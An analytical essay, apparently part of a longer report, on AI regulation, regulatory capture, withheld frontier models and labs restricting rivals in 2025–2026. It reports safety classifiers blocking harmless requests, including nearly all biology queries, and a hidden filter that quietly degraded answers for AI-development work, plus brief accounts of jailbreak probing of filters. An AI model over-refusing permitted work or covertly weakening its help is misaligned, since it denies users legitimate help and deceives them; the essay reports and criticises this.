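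Delay could cost more than any of this. The testing regime Amodei proposed in June 2026 would let the government block a release, whereas SB 53 doesn't make a developer wait for permission. If testing took three months, a large lab could keep selling its previous model, but a start-up with one product and monthly costs of $5 million would spend $15 million while it waited. A deadline for the government's decision would probably help small firms more than a shorter form.

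### What happened in other industries

Privacy law is the best-measured comparison. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

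One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17 percent. Sites tended to keep the large suppliers, especially those that Google and Facebook owned. They may have thought a large supplier had a better product or was less likely to get them into legal trouble, so the cost of paperwork for small suppliers wasn't the only cause. The same could happen in AI. Exempting a start-up from official tests wouldn't protect it if hospitals preferred models that had passed them.

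By the end of 2018, both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, sites still used 6 percent fewer suppliers and the market was 6.3 percent more concentrated. The damage may have been temporary, or websites may have stopped worrying, since regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites had also been using more of these suppliers for years, so it's hard to tell what would have happened without the law. Johnson and colleagues could see market shares but not prices, so their results don't show whether customers paid more.

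American airlines are a better example of safety rules leaving room for competition. The FAA oversaw their safety, while until 1978 another federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and it approved none. In 1978 Congress began to dismantle the board's controls but kept the safety rules. The board's power to refuse applicants, not the safety rules, had kept newcomers out. New airlines such as People Express then entered the market, average fares fell after inflation, and flying kept getting safer, though mergers later left four airlines with most of the market.

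Aircraft manufacturing, which Amodei uses as a comparison, is a less encouraging case. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets. The FAA takes years to certify a new design, but few companies would try to build an airliner even without the FAA, because developing one can cost more than $10 billion.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a fault or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see what people do with their copies or take them back, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

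An open-weight developer may be unable to follow a rule that requires it to monitor or withdraw its model. This is why SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models caused alarm. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but developers still worried about liability for what others did with modified versions. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown duty.

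SB 53 fits open models much better. It requires large developers to describe how they protect *unreleased* weights from theft, so a company can still choose to publish them. A developer must also report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but can't discover much about copies it doesn't run. That makes the duty easy to meet for open models, but less useful than it is for closed ones.

The difficulty of recalling an open model is also a safety problem. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the inability to withdraw it would be a very good reason not to publish it. For a far less dangerous model, a rule requiring the developer to monitor every user would ban open release without making anyone safer. It would make more sense to concentrate on tests before release, including attempts to strip out the safeguards as a malicious user would. A court order of the kind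 in Anthropic's leaked October draft would come too late, because it could stop a lab from serving a model but couldn't erase copies people had already downloaded.

Open developers aren't always small, either. Meta has released some of the best-known open-weight models, and its revenue is far above any threshold. An exemption for all open models would help Meta as well as a university laboratory. The EU exempts openly licensed models from some of the basic paperwork, unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk.

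### Computing costs or rules?

Amodei thinks computing costs are the main thing concentrating the industry. If he is right, rules are a minor part of the problem, because a company that can't raise the money for chips won't get far enough for the rules to matter. The available figures mostly support him. A hypothetical rule that cost $2 million to follow would add 2.5 percent to the cost of an $80 million training run and 0.2 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar one.

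That reasoning applies to the cost of complying but not to a power to refuse permission, as the airline applicants found. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argue on Econlib that the required investment already makes the AI market difficult to enter, and that regulatory capture would make entry "virtually impossible". They were writing about Altman's licensing proposal, and their argument is a good one against a licence that officials could withhold at their discretion. It is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which lets a company release its model once it has published the required documents.

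The balance could also change as training becomes more efficient. If developers could build today's $80 million model for $8 million, a $2 million duty would be 25 percent of the cost. At present the law would probably not apply, because a cheaper model would usually use less computation and fall below the threshold, even if it were just as dangerous. Governor Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. California's Department of Technology must now advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change SB 53's definitions. If lawmakers lower the threshold to cover cheap but dangerous models, they will also cover small companies that are now exempt. No threshold avoids this trade-off, though lawmakers could keep the duties for small companies light or help pay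 for their tests.

### Who might capture the rules?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture. The field is technically difficult, the stakes are high and a few firms hold much of the power, so officials may depend on those firms to tell them what is dangerous. Metcalf accepts that safety rules have wide support, and he reviews proposals for reducing the risk of capture. His argument is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that anyone has captured them yet.

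An earlier study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using the rules to affect competition. In one of those, an economist said that building regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Another expert thought AI companies weren't trying to build such barriers because they hadn't yet managed to make money from their products. The interviews took place in early 2024, and that reason no longer holds now that Anthropic's revenue is in the tens of billions.

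Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more concerned about how companies influence it. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that a company's own voluntary policy is the natural starting point for a law. Experts in nine interviews mentioned companies controlling what officials know, for example by withholding details of how they train their models. Small developers have much less opportunity to do either.

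AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 examples of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits. Because the count comes from news reports, it doesn't show how often such influence changes a law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It gives more weight to the risk that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, would put pressure on a central regulator.

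Smaller companies lobby for their own interests too. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former French official, had lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. A general revenue threshold is harder to tailor to one firm, but it still benefits some firms. When California's legislators raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections, every frontier developer with revenue between those amounts escaped the bill's full duties.

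## When labs keep a powerful model from the public, is that paternalism?

Labs sometimes keep a model from the public even though no law requires it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others online, so the company at first published only a version about a twelfth of the size.

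Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI wanted the delay to give researchers time to look for misuse and to build tools that recognise machine-written text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone. Two recent computer science graduates had published their own copy of the model in August, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

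It may be a little unfair to remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, as many people do. OpenAI said from the start that it wasn't sure the precaution was necessary, and the public lost very little by waiting nine months for a program whose text often wandered off the subject. But the fear rested on a forecast, and another group's copy of GPT-2 showed that withholding a model works only until someone else can build it.

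### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar decision about a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and didn't sell it to the public. The general-purpose model had turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did publish a 244-page account of the model's abilities and tests, the company's first for a model that customers couldn't buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

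The evidence of danger was much better than for GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in critical infrastructure. A criminal with the same model could have looked for them too. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

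Anthropic chose the organisations. Its launch partners were the technology companies NVIDIA, Broadcom, Apple, Cisco, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 others because, it said, they build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

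The criterion is sensible, and almost any such list would include Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. But it also covers thousands of organisations that Anthropic didn't pick, and several of those it did pick had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but it didn't announce until 9 June that it was planning a programme that would let security organisations apply "in a more systematic manner".

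Those without access still benefit in part, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a hospital gets no such help with a custom-built records system, and a small security firm has to compete with CrowdStrike without the best tool. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written after the June release, judged that the gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity had widened, partly because the restricted model was expensive as well as hard to get.

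Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for programming in general, so withholding it also affected people with no interest in hacking. Accountants and game designers had to do without it because Anthropic didn't yet have filters that could distinguish their work from an attacker's.

OpenAI had taken a somewhat different approach in February 2026, when it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals as well as companies verify their identity to use its models for more security work. In April it offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions, and argued that a company shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. An identity check is fairer to researchers who work alone, but it doesn't show what they intend to do. Picking well-known organisations reduces the risk of misuse but favours those that are already established.

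### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters, and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

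A sceptic could conclude that the April warning was exaggerated, but Anthropic may instead have used the time to build the safeguards. It said in April that it hoped to release such a model once it had them, and it reports doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the filters across a wide range of tasks, and didn't find one. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

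The filters are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request. They look for hacking, for biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. (They also cover some work on building AI models. Anthropic first applied that limit without telling users, then made it visible and called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded.)

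When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a flagged request stops the conversation until they edit it or choose another model. They can't turn off the classifiers, which also check files and search results that Fable 5 reads, so a user may trigger one with words they didn't type.

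### How many harmless requests do the filters catch?

Anthropic said at launch that the filters interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It deliberately sets the filters to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous.

Whether the classifiers are justified depends on what they prevent. Suppose one session in 100,000 comes from someone who could do serious harm, and the classifiers interrupt 4 percent of all sessions. They would interrupt about 4,000 sessions for each dangerous one. Giving a few thousand people a weaker answer is well worth it if that one session could help start an epidemic, but not nearly worth it if the session would only produce a slightly better phishing email.

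An average also hides which users are interrupted most. If 3 percent of sessions concern biology and the classifiers interrupt all of them, the average is low, but biologists can hardly use the model. This is close to what happened with Fable 5, which Anthropic later acknowledged it had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that in Anthropic's programming tool the classifier fired at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello". *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his complaint, in which he also called the switch "silent", although Anthropic had promised to tell users about it.

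In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. By the company's later standard, roughly six in seven of the earlier switches were therefore unnecessary. People could now get more help understanding symptoms or reading laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

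Anthropic's defence is that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter. This is a good defence of a temporary broad filter, but the billing is harder to defend. As of September, Anthropic charged for requests that the biology classifier stopped before the model had written anything, to discourage organised attempts to get round the classifier. A student whose innocent question about viruses was refused could still be charged for it.

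### For whose good?

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and most of these restrictions have a different purpose. When a virologist asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily and Fable 5 passes the question to a weaker model, the aim is to protect people who might catch the disease. The virologist may be entirely trustworthy and the block may be a mistake, but it isn't meant for her own good.

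OpenAI has used almost the same technique paternalistically. In September 2025 it began passing some ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of emotional distress to a more cautious model, even when a paying adult had chosen a different one. It mainly wanted to protect the user. Some users complained that OpenAI was treating them like children. The following month Altman conceded that restrictions meant to protect people's mental health had made ChatGPT less useful to many adults who had no mental health problems, and he promised to relax the restrictions.

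Paternalism isn't always wrong. Mill thought a passer-by could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man presumably didn't want to fall into the river. If the man knew about the danger and wanted to cross anyway, the passer-by should let him go. Someone in an acute crisis may be more like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. An adult who wants to write a bleak novel, or to talk through a bereavement with the model he is used to, is more like the man who knows the risk. Software that reads a few messages will often confuse the two.

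The person who asked Fable 5 about her blood test in June is harder to classify. The filter made her worse off even though she wasn't dangerous. Anthropic blocked her question because its classifier couldn't reliably tell her from a poisoner, not because the company thought she couldn't cope with the answer. Her complaint is that the restriction was disproportionate. That is often a better objection to what labs do than paternalism, because people can measure things like how many harmless users a filter stops and how long the company takes to fix it.

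Zuckerberg's charge of paternalism therefore mostly doesn't apply to Mythos. His other objection, that a small group of experts shouldn't decide for everyone, doesn't depend on whom the experts are trying to benefit.

### May a company draw the line?

A locksmith can refuse to teach a stranger to pick locks, and no one would ask what authority he had. Anthropic can argue that it may likewise refuse access to its models. It also knew more about Mythos Preview than any official did, and no American law had set up a process for deciding who should get such a model. If Anthropic had waited for one, it would have had to either withhold the model from everyone, including defenders, or sell it to everyone.

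But the stranger can easily find another locksmith, while only a few companies can build a model like Mythos. When one of them decides which biologists or security teams may use it, the company acts rather like a professional licensing body. With medicines, a public agency rather than the manufacturer decides whether a drug needs a prescription, and a patient can ask a second doctor. By late November, security teams and life scientists could apply to Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic decided both what needed vetting and who passed.

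Competition discourages companies from overprotecting their users, but it also makes it harder for them to protect third parties. If ChatGPT is too protective of its adult users, they can move to a rival that isn't, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to loosen its limits. Someone who wants to make a weapon can also move to a less careful rival, and the people he might hurt have no say in which company he uses. So when a company acts alone to protect third parties, its authority is useful mainly as a stopgap. The company can act before a government does, but it can't bind its rivals, and it shouldn't be the final judge of who deserves access. Limits for the user's own good need less public oversight if the company tells adults about them and lets them opt out.

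### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement that the model was safe enough. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which governments normally apply to weapons and sensitive technology. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

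The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so these tests aren't neutral, but anyone with access to those models and the report could repeat them.

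On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

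Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government's letter to the company hadn't given details of the security concern. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

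Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic, which is a natural reason to want the government to decide who gets a dangerous model. The June order did this poorly because it sorted people by passport. On paper, an American fraudster could keep using Fable 5 and a German doctor could not. Anthropic's filters make mistakes, but they at least depend on what someone asks. The government did have the right to overrule the company, and a real flaw in the safeguards would have justified acting within hours. But it had no published standard that Anthropic or anyone else could have used to dispute the decision.

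The suspension also illustrates the worry behind Britain's review of its dependence on American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but any British hospital or bank that relied on the model still lost it late on a Friday night because of a US government order. A lab that restricts a model for safety reasons can at least plan the change with its customers. Foreign customers are also subject to the decisions of the US government, which answers to American voters rather than their own.

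### The pause on general release

At the end of November, Anthropic went back to something like its position in April. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had separately delayed training its next model, and Amodei said he might extend that delay beyond January. The pause doesn't withdraw models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2.

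Anthropic backed the announcement by reassigning staff. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from its model-building teams. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. The rise makes the announcement look like less of a sacrifice, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have affected the price.

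While general release is paused, Anthropic can still use a new model itself and offer it to approved customers. The longer the pause lasts, the further the public could fall behind those with access, and the more it matters who approves them. In 2019, outsiders could get around OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 by building their own version for $50,000, but hardly anyone could build their own successor to Mythos. Anthropic could make the pause easier to judge by publishing the conditions for ending it, including how hard the new filters must be to break and how many harmless requests they may block.

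## Have labs used safety restrictions against their rivals?

One of Fable 5's filters affected people who build AI models, some of whom compete with Anthropic. When the model went on sale on 9 June 2026, Anthropic described the filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation in the launch announcement, but mentioned this one only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

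The passage was about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines (which feed a new model the huge amount of text it first learns from), building the systems that spread training across many chips, and designing the chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but the user wouldn't know that the answers were worse than usual.

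Anthropic said it could do this by changing the user's prompt before it reached the model, steering the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training to change its behaviour. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

That is a small share of all traffic, but it could be a large share of the affected organisations' requests. If they sent 1 percent of all requests, about 3 percent of theirs would get a weakened answer, and they couldn't tell which. If a university team asked how to divide a training run among 500 chips and wasted $50,000 of computing time on the mediocre plan it got, it would probably blame its own idea.

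Anthropic gave two reasons for the limits. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Those terms mostly restrain customers who intend to follow them, so a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The first reason is about safety and the second is at least partly about business. In a later chapter of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic called the limits "competitive use safeguards".

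### The lab kept the full model for itself

AI researchers noticed the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Some of the angriest came from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters on hacking and biology, even if they were frustrating, but asked why AI research didn't get a visible filter too. He concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics".

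Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called Anthropic's policy "secret sabotage". He thought it greatly strengthened the motive claim, the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai made the most damaging objection, that Anthropic said it feared faster AI progress but kept using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening the model for everyone else who tried to do such research. Howard concluded that frontier AI would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

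The system card supports him on the facts. Anthropic (2026) reported "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, before release. It also concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers and hadn't caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Anthropic feared that the model could accelerate other labs, but it had used the model most and its own progress hadn't sped up that much. A lab that is further behind might gain more from the model than Anthropic did, and a cautious company might still want to act early. But it could have begun by limiting its own research, which wouldn't have required anyone else's consent.

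Anthropic's best reply is that the same tool is less dangerous when a careful developer has it. This is the same argument as its calculated bet, and it leaves Anthropic to judge its own carefulness. It also doesn't justify the filter well. Anthropic described no exception for developers with good safeguards, so a careful lab would have received the same weakened help as a reckless one.

Howard, quoted by Willison, suggested the reverse arrangement, in which the lab with the best model agrees not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may. He thought that "by definition" the frontier then wouldn't advance, but the second-placed lab could use the leader's model to overtake it, which would advance the frontier. His rule would narrow the gap between labs more reliably than it would slow them down. Howard doesn't want to slow AI research himself. He was arguing that a company that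 does, and has the best model, should start with itself. The "speed limit" that Amodei proposed in November goes some way towards this, since it would be a law and would cover Anthropic too.

The hidden limits also hindered safety research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that researchers who study how models work internally, or how to train them to behave safely, couldn't tell whether their projects counted as frontier development, and many were reluctant to use Fable 5. Users couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have lost a good way to learn when the filter was too broad.

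### What changed, and what stayed

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its apology and explanation. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible filter to find out what triggers it, so the filter has to be hard to beat and takes time to build. It wanted to release the model quickly, and it thought a hidden filter could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests.

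The point about probing is sound, since Britain's AI Security Institute had recently published an attack that repeatedly changes a prompt and checks each time whether the filter reacts. But the same reasoning applies to hacking and biological weapons, which seem more dangerous, and Anthropic had chosen visible filters for those. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this objection, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't address it.

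From that week, the filter, like the others, visibly passed flagged requests to a weaker model. Developers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that the visible filter would stop harmless requests more often for a while. One researcher soon reported being moved to the weaker model while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He could see the switch and use a different model.

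Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and its help page, updated for Fable 5.1, lists distributed training, chip design and some programming for "certain non-standard chips" among the requests it blocks. The same page mentions plans to widen access for cyberdefence and biology research, but no such plan for people who build AI models. A vetting scheme would help to distinguish the two motives, because if Anthropic mainly fears careless developers, it could give careful ones access, as it does with biologists.

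In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson also gave a new reason for the filter, saying it would stop foreign adversaries from eroding an American advantage by using Claude to improve their own chips. That could explain the item about non-standard chips, because Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips have to write software for other chips. It does much less to explain why an American university can't get help with a pretraining pipeline.

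Lambert gave Anthropic credit for the quick change but said it didn't fully repair trust. Mowshowitz was more forgiving about the restriction itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help anyone else build frontier models, even if its motives were "a little from column A, a little from column B". A company doesn't normally have to help its competitors. The strongest complaint is that Anthropic deceived its customers by selling them a tool and planning to make it work badly without telling them. Fear of catastrophe might excuse that if the danger were immediate and no visible filter were possible, but Anthropic showed within days that a visible filter was possible.

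### Contracts and cut-offs

The ban on building competitors is much older than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Since Claude can write software, draft contracts and answer customers' questions, many products might count as competing. The consumer terms are even broader, and on a literal reading would bar a student from using Claude to train any machine-learning model.

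Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model* gives both safety and commercial reasons for restricting how customers train models on Claude's answers. Such a model may lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic can't see how people use it. Customers who train competing models are also using Anthropic's investment to build "direct competitors to our service". The safety concern about copying Claude's abilities into a model without safeguards doesn't apply to a firm that builds a rival bookkeeping assistant.

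In June 2025 Anthropic used its control over access to Claude against OpenAI, its biggest competitor. It sharply cut the access of Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. After the purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf, Anthropic restored the tool's access to Claude.

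Then, around the start of August, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. *Wired* reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding product before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

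Both cut-offs can be explained without fear of extinction. Anthropic justified the second by citing the contract, as any software company might have. The exception for safety testing suggests that Anthropic saw a difference between stopping a rival from copying its product and stopping it from checking the product for dangers. The hidden limits of 2026 blurred that difference, because outside researchers measuring how well Fable 5 could build AI models might unknowingly have tested the weakened version.

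### Restrictions on China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. A Chinese group could no longer get access to Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to help their own models compete with American ones.

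An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was at least a few percent of its revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion a year. The loss is some evidence of a motive besides money, because a company that only wanted money might have kept those customers. But the rule could also have helped Anthropic commercially, since some of the customers belonged to groups that were building rival models.

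In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. It said the copying endangered national security because the resulting models might lack Claude's protections against misuse, and argued that this was a reason for tighter controls on chips.

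Lambert thinks Anthropic hasn't published enough facts to make its claims fully believable, or explained why it can't stop the copying itself. He suspects that a complete defence would make the models less capable and so less profitable. If so, the labs are asking governments to solve a problem that they could reduce themselves by accepting lower profits. He also has little sympathy for them if Chinese labs are simply paying for answers and using the product as intended, even where the terms forbid it, though fake accounts are harder to excuse.

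Amodei has pressed for controls on chip exports since at least January 2025, when he argued that they could keep China from matching American AI. A year later, at Davos, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Export controls handicap foreign labs and leave more chips for American labs, which were short of them. But they give Anthropic no special advantage over OpenAI or Google, so Amodei's support for them is weak evidence of a plan to suppress competition at home. It is better evidence that Anthropic wants American companies in general to stay ahead, which Amodei says openly.

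### Do labs that fear less behave differently?

To show that fear leads labs to exclude rivals, a critic has to compare labs that fear catastrophe to different degrees. If a company that dismisses the risk of extinction writes the same contract as one that fears it, fear isn't needed to explain the contract.

| Company | What its leaders have said about catastrophe | Limits on building competitors |
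|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent | No competing products or services, including models |
| xAI | Musk has often put the risk at 10 to 20 percent | No competing models or services |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction | No use of outputs to develop competing models |
| Google | Hassabis signed it too, and calls the risk "non-zero" | No use of its AI services to develop competing models |
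| Meta | Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, dismissed the fear | Llama 2 and Llama 3 could not be used to improve other language models; dropped in July 2024 |

All five labs have at some point tried to stop people from using their models to build rival ones. The two whose leaders give the highest risk estimates also have the broadest terms. This doesn't support the fear explanation, because the extra restrictions cover ordinary competing services, such as bookkeeping assistants, and banning those does nothing to prevent extinction.

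Meta is the most useful case because it imposed the ban even though its leaders were never very worried about catastrophe. It dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, when it was trying to make its models the standard that other developers built on. Even then it kept a clause requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice its largest competitors, to ask for a separate licence.

Companies outside AI write similar clauses for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, bars direct competitors from using its services without its consent.

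The other exclusions have parallels at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account in December 2023 after The Verge reported that the Chinese company was using OpenAI's technology to develop its own model. In July 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's ownership rule, OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China. Both OpenAI and Google have complained about rivals copying their models' answers. OpenAI has supported chip controls on China, while Google complained in March 2025 that the broader export rules of the time overburdened American cloud companies. Google's position isn't surprising either, since it runs one of the largest of those companies.

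OpenAI has sometimes been more open about having mixed motives. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. In September 2024, it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. In its passage about Fable 5, Anthropic also cited both safety and competition, but it put safety first and discussed it at greater length.

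Commerce therefore explains most of this conduct. Fear may explain some of the rest: an ownership rule that cost Anthropic sales, its unusually insistent campaign for export controls, and the filter on AI development. When Fable 5 came out, none of the other four companies had announced a similar filter. The filter was also narrower than the contract. It weakened Fable 5 for work that could produce another frontier model, as one would expect from Anthropic's stated fear, but not for building rival coding tools, which compete directly with one of Anthropic's most profitable products.

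The comparison can't settle the matter, because Anthropic differed from the others in more than its fear. It had just released the most capable public model, so it also had the most to lose by helping rivals catch up. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that fear and profit are hard to separate because the company sincerely believes its safety reasons. It calls their convenience for Anthropic's business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". It also infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should make frontier models. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect drew the same conclusion, according to Futurism. That is a lot to infer from one filter, but Anthropic did treat other people's AI research as a hazard while continuing its own.

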